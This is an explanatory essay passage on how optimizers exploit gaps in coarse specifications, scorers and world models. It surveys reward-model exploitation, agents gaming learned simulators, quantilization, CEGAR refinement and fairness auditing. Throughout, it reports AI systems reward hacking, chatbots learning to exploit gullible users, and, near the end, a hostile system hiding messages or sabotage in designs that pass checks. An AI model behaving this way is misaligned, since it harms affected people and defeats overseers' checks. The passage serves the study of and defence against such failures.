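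The harm from a scorer's errors depends on which answers it misjudges. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates the effect of reversing a scorer's rankings in different places. Errors among the best answers do little damage under light optimization but ruin performance under heavy optimization. A scorer that ranks only the top 10 percent correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one under moderate optimization. For a coarse specification, this means checking the plans a strong search would return, because accuracy on typical plans offers little protection.

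### Planners that exploit their models

The closest test of harm in unmodeled sub-states comes from planners that work inside a learned simulation, because they can exploit details that the simulation leaves out.

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the modeled monsters from firing at all. In one nearly deterministic version of the model, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did. Agents trained there usually got the maximum score of 2,100, then did worse than random play in the real game. Adding randomness to the model made such exploits harder to find, but *World Models* (2018) reports that too much left the agent unable to learn.

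Flaws of this kind can be hard to see in a simulation's images. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) compares simulated and real play in 26 Atari games, using three families of world models. Errors in the predicted score cluster at moments when a player gains points or the game ends, and the images at those moments do not look wrong.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, for large sets of policies, nearly every imperfect model is exploitable, meaning it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. But the theorem shows only that such a pair exists. A planner might never choose between those two policies, or might lose very little by choosing the wrong one. The paper also proves that planning over a short enough horizon avoids all but small reversals.

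Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect of strengthening the search. Their simulated robots planned by generating 256 random variations on a sensible course of action, scoring each one and averaging them. A stronger search gave more weight to the highest-scoring variations. The scorer had learned from judgments by people or programs about which of two clips showed better behavior. In the main tests, the planner used the simulator's true physics, so any exploitation was due to the scorer.

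| Task | Source of the scores | True return, gentle search | True return, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Crowd workers' labels | 480 | 262 |
| Running | Perfect scorer | 884 | 980 |
| Opening a drawer | 500 synthetic labels | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer | 2,000 synthetic labels | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate | 500 synthetic labels | 950 | 436 |
| Sliding a plate | 2,000 synthetic labels | 977 | 319 |

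With a perfect scorer, the runner did better as the search got stronger, so the loss with the learned scorer came from that scorer's errors. More labels fixed the problem for the drawer but not for the plate. With 300 pairs labeled by one of the researchers, the weakest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, and the stronger settings opened it in none. Those labels matched the true ranking almost 98 percent of the time on pairs where the researcher picked a winner. For a hopping robot, strong search lowered the return even with a perfect scorer, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead. That result is therefore weak evidence of exploitation.

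Bakshi and Bose also prove a bound that requires no assumption about tails. If the scorer's errors across N plans have a standard deviation of σ, the error on the chosen plan can be as large as σ√(N − 1), which is about 16σ for 256 plans. This worst case grows at the same rate as the Pareto example, while the highest of N normally distributed scores grows only as √(2 log N).

Their safest remedy limits how hard the planner searches according to the size of the errors, which they estimate from 100 pairs of plans ranked by quality. It kept 86 to 94 percent of the original policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks. But it cannot detect a bias that the scorer shares with the person who ranks the pairs, such as overlooking a harm that nobody has thought of.

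Other planners show little sign of exploitation. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated its return by about 2 units, but the overestimate was hardly larger for a method that followed the model's gradients than for one that sampled at random. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small gaps between predicted and actual returns on the one task it examines in detail, probably because the planner plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step. Those advantages would not extend to a freight planner that commits trucks and depots for years.

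### Can an ordinary search reach the extremes?

Most of the alarming results concern plans far outside the normal range. A planner that isn't searching for flaws may never find one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar distinction, in which typical outputs avoid extremal failure and a system leaves the typical range only by optimizing too hard.

The best evidence for this reply comes from Kwa and colleagues, who examined two reward models then in use. In 16,000 ordinary responses from a chatbot, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. They then searched for text that would score as high as possible. The best they found scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, and sampling from the chatbot at random would take about 10<sup>582</sup> attempts to produce it. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and the models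 date from 2024 or earlier.

However, several searches found flaws they weren't designed to look for. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent was trained only to survive, and Bakshi and Bose's planner needed just 256 random variations. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robots that choose among candidate actions using scores for safety and task success. It finds that a robot with more candidates increasingly picks ones whose scores are too optimistic. It tests remedies with only 75 candidates.

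Searching in repeated rounds can also get much further from the average than drawing the same number of plans at once. If a planner draws 1,000 plans at once from a normal distribution, the best will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Suppose it instead draws 100, keeps the best, draws 100 more around that one, and continues for ten rounds. Each round adds about 2.5 standard deviations, for a total of 25, provided the spread stays the same and nothing limits how far the plans can move. No feasible number of independent draws would get that far. Training works in rounds like these, which may be why Yang and colleagues' models went wrong within a few hundred steps while random sampling from a chatbot found nothing unusual.

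So a freight planner that picks the cheapest of a million routes like those human dispatchers choose will probably pick a familiar kind of route, while one that keeps modifying its own best plan can quickly arrive at unfamiliar ones. But plan B is not an extreme plan, and a planner could find it by comparing only two plans.

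## Can the specification be refined faster than the optimizer finds its gaps?

Once a city learns about plan B, it can cap pollution in every neighborhood. The planner may then find a cheap plan that harms a single street, or one that releases the whole day's pollution while children walk to school, and the city has to catch that plan too. People can try to find gaps faster than the planner does, or they can try to avoid this race with a specification or planner that stays reasonably safe even where gaps remain.

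### Assuming the worst about every cell

A verifier that has only the city's average can allow for the worst case, in which all the pollution falls on one neighborhood. The cap must then drop from 5 to below 0.2, which rules out even the harmless plan A. Protecting smaller areas requires an even lower cap. Keeping each of 10,000 streets below 20 units would take a cap below 0.002.

Critics of guaranteed safe AI expect this kind of caution to leave systems unable to do anything useful, and some defenders agree that this is the most likely way for the approach to fail.

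A different coarse variable can give the same guarantee using far fewer resources. Averaging a higher power of the pollution figures makes concentrated pollution count for more.

| Quantity the city caps | Cap must be below | Pollution allowed if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average of squares | 4 | 2 |
| Average of fourth powers | 1,600 | 6.3 |

Each of these caps keeps every neighborhood below 20 units, but only the last one allows plan A. With that cap, though, the world model needs almost as much information as it would to predict each neighborhood's pollution. Small errors also matter more. If the model underestimates pollution in the dirtiest neighborhood by a tenth, the fourth power of that estimate is about a third too low.

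### Splitting only the cells that cause trouble

Engineers who verify hardware and software have a standard way to add detail only where they need it, called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*.

1. The verifier tries to prove the specification in a coarse model. If it succeeds, the work is done.
2. If it fails, it produces a counterexample, which is a case the coarse model allows and the specification forbids.
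3. A more detailed model tests whether that case can really happen. If it can, the plan is unsafe.
4. If it cannot, the coarse model raised a false alarm. The engineers split the cell responsible and start again.

Suppose the specification requires every neighborhood to stay below 20 units, and the coarse model starts with only the average across the city's 100 neighborhoods. For plan A, that average allows 480 units in one neighborhood, so the verifier raises an alarm. The detailed model shows 4.8 units in every neighborhood, so the alarm is false. Splitting the city into ten districts of ten neighborhoods doesn't remove the alarm, because a district that averages 4.8 could still have 48 units in one neighborhood. Splitting each district into blocks of at most four neighborhoods proves that the plan meets the specification, because no neighborhood in a block that averages 4.8 can have more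 than 19.2 units. The proof uses 30 block averages instead of 100 neighborhood figures.

Uneven plans can need even fewer figures. If nine districts average 1 unit, none of their neighborhoods can exceed 10, so only the tenth district needs splitting and 12 are enough. Plan B fails at the first alarm because the detailed model confirms that five neighborhoods reach 96.

The loop works here because the specification already mentions neighborhoods. Under the original cap on the average, plan B would pass at the first step and the loop would stop before splitting anything. The detailed model must also be able to represent the harm. So this method can choose the resolution automatically, but people still have to decide what counts as harm.

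In a research agenda, Delgrange proposes a similar loop, still untested, for agents that learn their world model as they work. A language model writes a candidate world model as a program, and a verifier tests it and reports counterexamples. The language model then revises the program, the agent acts on it and gathers new data, and the cycle repeats. If a blocked corridor in the warehouse invalidates part of the original task description, for example, the language model rewrites the description and generates a new program from it.

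Researchers can already learn simplified world models and bound their abstraction error, which is how far a model departs from the real system. But Delgrange notes that current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume that the agent has explored everywhere or that its data will keep coming from the same situations. An optimizer that discovers a new shortcut breaks both assumptions. Delgrange wants estimates that change as the agent learns and limit how far ahead it may plan. For example, if a plan can tolerate a total error of 0.1 and errors add up, an agent could plan 100 steps ahead on familiar routes with an error of 0.001 per step, but only five steps on an unfamiliar route with an error of 0.02 per step.

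This would help with the unseen forklifts, because the verifier could mark the shortcut as uncertified, but not with plan B, where the measured error is zero.

### Inspecting the plans an optimizer would choose

Someone has to find a harm before it can be added to a specification, and inspecting typical plans is a slow way to find it. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) calculate how slow this is. In their setting, developers plan to train a language model against a cheap automated judge, but first pay experts to grade some answers and correct the judge wherever it disagrees with them. The developers have to decide which answers the experts should grade.

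The simplest case has one good answer and K bad ones that the judge wrongly prefers. The untrained model gives bad answers with a small total probability ε, and each expert grade corrects the judge only on the answer graded. Suppose K is 100 and ε is one in a thousand. If the experts grade typical answers, then even after 71,000 grades there is at least a 95 percent chance that the judge still has enough errors for strong training to make the model give bad answers almost every time.

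The alternative is *envelope sampling*. For every possible answer, the developers take the highest probability that any model trained against a judge similar to the current one would give it. They sample answers in proportion to these probabilities. In the same example, about 1,500 grades are enough to find and correct all 100 errors with 95 percent probability, and no other sampling rule does substantially better. In experiments on clinical notes and on a sycophancy task, corrections based on envelope samples reduced exploitation of the judge, while exploitation persisted after corrections based on typical answers.

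A city could do something similar without sending out any trucks. It would run the planner under several slightly different specifications and have people inspect the winning plans. The inspectors would find plan B quickly, provided they looked at neighborhoods. But the method assumes that the true goal is fairly close to the current judge, which Dandapanthula and colleagues concede is usually impossible to verify. The experts can also correct only the harms they recognize.

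### An auditor that searches while the learner adapts

Correcting the harm to one group at a time can push it onto another. Kearns and colleagues deal with this by treating training as a game between two programs.

1. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest total of mistakes and penalties.
2. The auditor searches for the subgroup that most exceeds the unfairness limit and puts its whole penalty budget on that subgroup.
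3. The learner responds to the penalties from all earlier rounds, so moving harm back to a group the auditor has already named is costly.
4. After many rounds, the result is a random mixture of the learner's classifiers.

They prove that the mixture makes almost as few mistakes as possible under the limit, and that no subgroup in the chosen collection exceeds the limit by more than a small tolerance. The proof assumes that both programs can solve their search problems. The auditor's problem amounts to learning a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from protected features such as color and sex, because a rule that predicts who gets rejected also describes a group that fares badly. Learning such rules is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple combinations of attributes, though ordinary learning methods often succeed.

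The guarantee can also take many rounds to reach. With 10,000 records, 95 percent confidence and a tolerance of 0.1, their formula gives about 15 million rounds, and plan B's score of 0.0475 would still fall within the tolerance. The version in their experiments was much faster, but they prove only that it reaches the guarantee eventually.

A mixture can be fair on average and still do harm every day. Suppose the freight planner rotates plan B among 20 corridors, with a different five neighborhoods along each. Every neighborhood averages 4.8 units a day, so an auditor who checks only these averages finds no group with more than its share. But each neighborhood gets all 96 of its units on one day in 20. If a single day at that level does harm, the rotation harms all 100 neighborhoods instead of five.

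*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses a related loop to correct predictions. The algorithm looks for a group in which predictions at some level are wrong on average, shifts those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more such errors. Each correction improves overall accuracy, so the loop must end. The goal is to protect every group that an efficient computation could identify from the available data, including groups nobody has thought to name.

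The data and computing time an audit needs depend on what the auditor asks for. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound on the data needed, going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the amount, while halving the size of the smallest protected group multiplies it by about 2.8 and halving the permitted error multiplies it by about 45. Computing time is the bigger obstacle to covering many groups, because it grows in proportion to their number. They show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can avoid a steep increase in computing time for every collection of groups.

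### Groups the auditor cannot recognize

An optimizer may be able to tell people apart in ways the auditor cannot. In Kearns and colleagues' model, the auditor may not see some of the classifier's inputs, or even know they exist, such as consumer data bought by a credit-scoring company. Suppose a lender rejects everyone who shops at a certain discount store. If such shoppers make up a tenth of every combination of color and sex, an auditor who sees only color and sex will find equal approval rates across these groups.

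Giving the auditor the same data would close that gap, but the optimizer may still recognize more complicated patterns than the auditor can search for. The chatbots that learned to exploit gullible users picked them out partly from how a conversation developed, which is hard to write down as a list of attributes. Protection for "every efficiently identifiable group" covers only groups the auditor's computations can identify, so it weakens as the optimizer gets more capable, unless the auditor improves at the same pace.

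The auditor does have one advantage, because a planner that harms people to save money doesn't choose them at random. They must differ from others in something that affects its costs, so an auditor can start from the savings and work back to the people. Asking why plan B costs 20 less is an easier way to find the five neighborhoods than searching every possible set of five.

At the other extreme, an auditor with no restrictions will nearly always find a badly served group, even if it consists only of the people the model misjudged. Hansen and colleagues point out that describing such a group may take a rule as complicated as the model, and that serving it well could require a perfect model. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that if a group of borrowers repays more often than a model predicted, the algorithm may have neglected them, or they may just have been lucky.

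Suppose a model misjudges 4 percent of people purely by chance. Among 1,000 people, the roughly 40 it misjudged form a group with a 100 percent error rate, so finding a harmed group after the event is weak evidence that an optimizer moved harm there. New data can help distinguish chance from a real pattern. If the errors were due to chance, the same people would have an error rate of about 4 percent in the next round of decisions. If the rate stays high, the auditor has found a real pattern.

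### Holding the rest of the world still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing an incomplete objective can drive down the attributes it omits. They also study ways to prevent this, such as forbidding the robot to change any omitted attribute. Their Proposition 2 shows that the proxy can then match true utility exactly in every state the robot may reach, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility.

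The last column of this table applies the restriction to their recommender example, in which the proxy leaves out diversity and well-being.

| Starting state | Utility at start | Final utility, no restriction | Final utility, diversity and well-being held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | 14.1 | 20 |
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 | 14.1 | 16 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 14.1 | 16 |

The restriction gives a better result in every row. But in the middle row the robot can do nothing, because diversity and well-being already take up nearly all the resources and it isn't allowed to touch them. The best possible utility is 20, so people miss a gain of 4.

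The bigger difficulty is keeping a large set of attributes unchanged when nobody has listed them. Checking billions of variables is one attempt to approximate this. A strict version of that check would forbid the freight planner from adding any pollution to any street, which would rule out most deliveries.

### Updating the objective in time

The other approach lets people revise the proxy as they watch the robot work. Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing, because before the next review the robot could destroy a million units of well-being to gain a millionth of a unit of revenue, which counts as progress on the proxy. By Proposition 3, the choice with the best worst-case outcome is therefore to switch the robot off immediately.

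Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning it doesn't waste resources. It may lower diversity, but only as much as it must to raise the proxy. By Theorem 3, the attributes to put in the proxy are then those with the highest sensitivity, where a little more of the scarce resource would add the most utility. As long as the robot stays close enough to its starting state, any improvement in that proxy also makes people better off.

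At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement quality are seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, so they belong in the proxy. Utility rises from 16 to 20 as the robot moves to (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four are equally sensitive and people should stop it. Suppose the robot raises revenue and engagement quality at a steady rate and reaches that point in four weeks. If people don't review it until week six, it will be at (7, 7, 1, 1) and utility will have fallen back to 16, where it started.

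Proposition 4 shows that if the robot cannot leave the safe region between reviews, regular updates guarantee steady improvement until no choice of attributes for the proxy stands out. The guarantee therefore depends on how fast the world changes, which can be much slower than the search. A freight planner may compare a million plans in an hour, but none of them causes pollution until the trucks leave. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A city that approved routes one day at a time would have a chance to catch plan B after a day, but it would have no such chance with a depot it had already built.

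Combining both remedies removes the speed limit. In Proposition 5, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and everything else is held fixed. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the robot first trades revenue against well-being until both are 5, then does the same with engagement quality and diversity. Utility rises from 16 to 18, then to 20. The robot cannot overshoot because at each step it maximizes what people want from the attributes it may change.

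These guarantees hold only if people know how sensitive every attribute is, including those they leave out of the proxy. In the recommender example, they would have to notice well-being falling even though it is extremely hard to measure. The robot must also not interfere with their ability to update it. The results therefore work well when the problem is a limit on how much an objective can mention at once, but they help little with a harm that nobody knows about.

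### Choosing at random among good ordinary plans

Restricting the optimizer instead of the specification may limit unknown harms. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called *quantilization*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans human dispatchers would produce. It ranks them by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

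No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the dispatchers, so expected harm cannot exceed 1/q times its level under them. This holds for any kind of harm, modeled or not. MIRI reports that, among strategies within this bound, quantilization does best on the objective. The table shows the highest possible chance of a harmful plan.

| How the planner chooses | If 1 in 1,000 dispatcher plans is harmful | If 20 in 1,000 are harmful |
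|---|---|---|
| Any dispatcher plan | 0.1% | 2% |
| From the cheapest 10 percent | 1% | 20% |
| From the cheapest 1 percent | 10% | 100% |

So the guarantee is only as good as the dispatchers' own plans. If they already send trucks down the short corridor fairly often, and those plans are their cheapest, a quantilizer will send trucks that way much more often.

This bound is stronger than a limit on average departure from normal behavior. A policy can satisfy that limit while making a one-in-a-million disaster a thousand times more likely, whereas a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent can make it at most ten times more likely. The bound also addresses the worry that a system with modest goals might build a ruthless optimizer to achieve them. Human dispatchers would hardly ever build one, so neither would a quantilizer.

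MIRI warns that quantilizers behave poorly when the same choice comes up repeatedly. Suppose dispatchers use the corridor on one day in ten, independently each day, and it harms people only if trucks use it ten days in a row. Under the dispatchers, the chance of harm in any given ten days is one in ten billion. If the corridor plans are the cheapest tenth, a planner that picks from the cheapest tenth every morning will use the corridor every day. The harm becomes certain even though the planner stays within its bound each day. Choosing among complete ten-day schedules would avoid this, since no schedule could become more than ten times as likely as it was under the dispatchers, but it would require a trusted distribution over whole schedules.

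How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to one of the researchers in a 2026 discussion of risk-averse AI in Forethought's newsletter. A city could build one for freight today by drawing a thousand plans from its records and picking from the hundred cheapest, but training a general-purpose AI to act this way across all its decisions is much harder.

### Specifications with only one acceptable answer

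If a specification accepts exactly one output, an AI system has no freedom to put anything harmful into the details. Sorting a list of different numbers, for example, has only one correct output. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI propose using such specifications to protect against a hostile system that might hide messages or sabotage in a design that passes every check. The verifier would demand a proof that the answer is correct and a proof that it is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or refuse, which is a single yes-or-no choice, or one bit of information. A weaker version limits the number of acceptable answers. If there are 1,024, the system's choice among them can carry at most ten bits.

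Critics ask how much economically valuable work fits this description. Good advice, a readable report or a sensible building design can take many forms, and nobody knows how to write a formal specification that accepts only one. The defenders largely agree about open-ended conversation and focus instead on areas such as verified software, electrical grids and supply chains. Even there, problems often have many equally good solutions. A tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first in alphabetical order, can always single one out, but proving that no acceptable solution comes earlier may be much harder than finding one that works.

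Having a unique answer also doesn't fix a specification that omits the harm. For example, "the cheapest plan with an average of at most 5 units" can have exactly one answer, and between plans A and B that answer is plan B.
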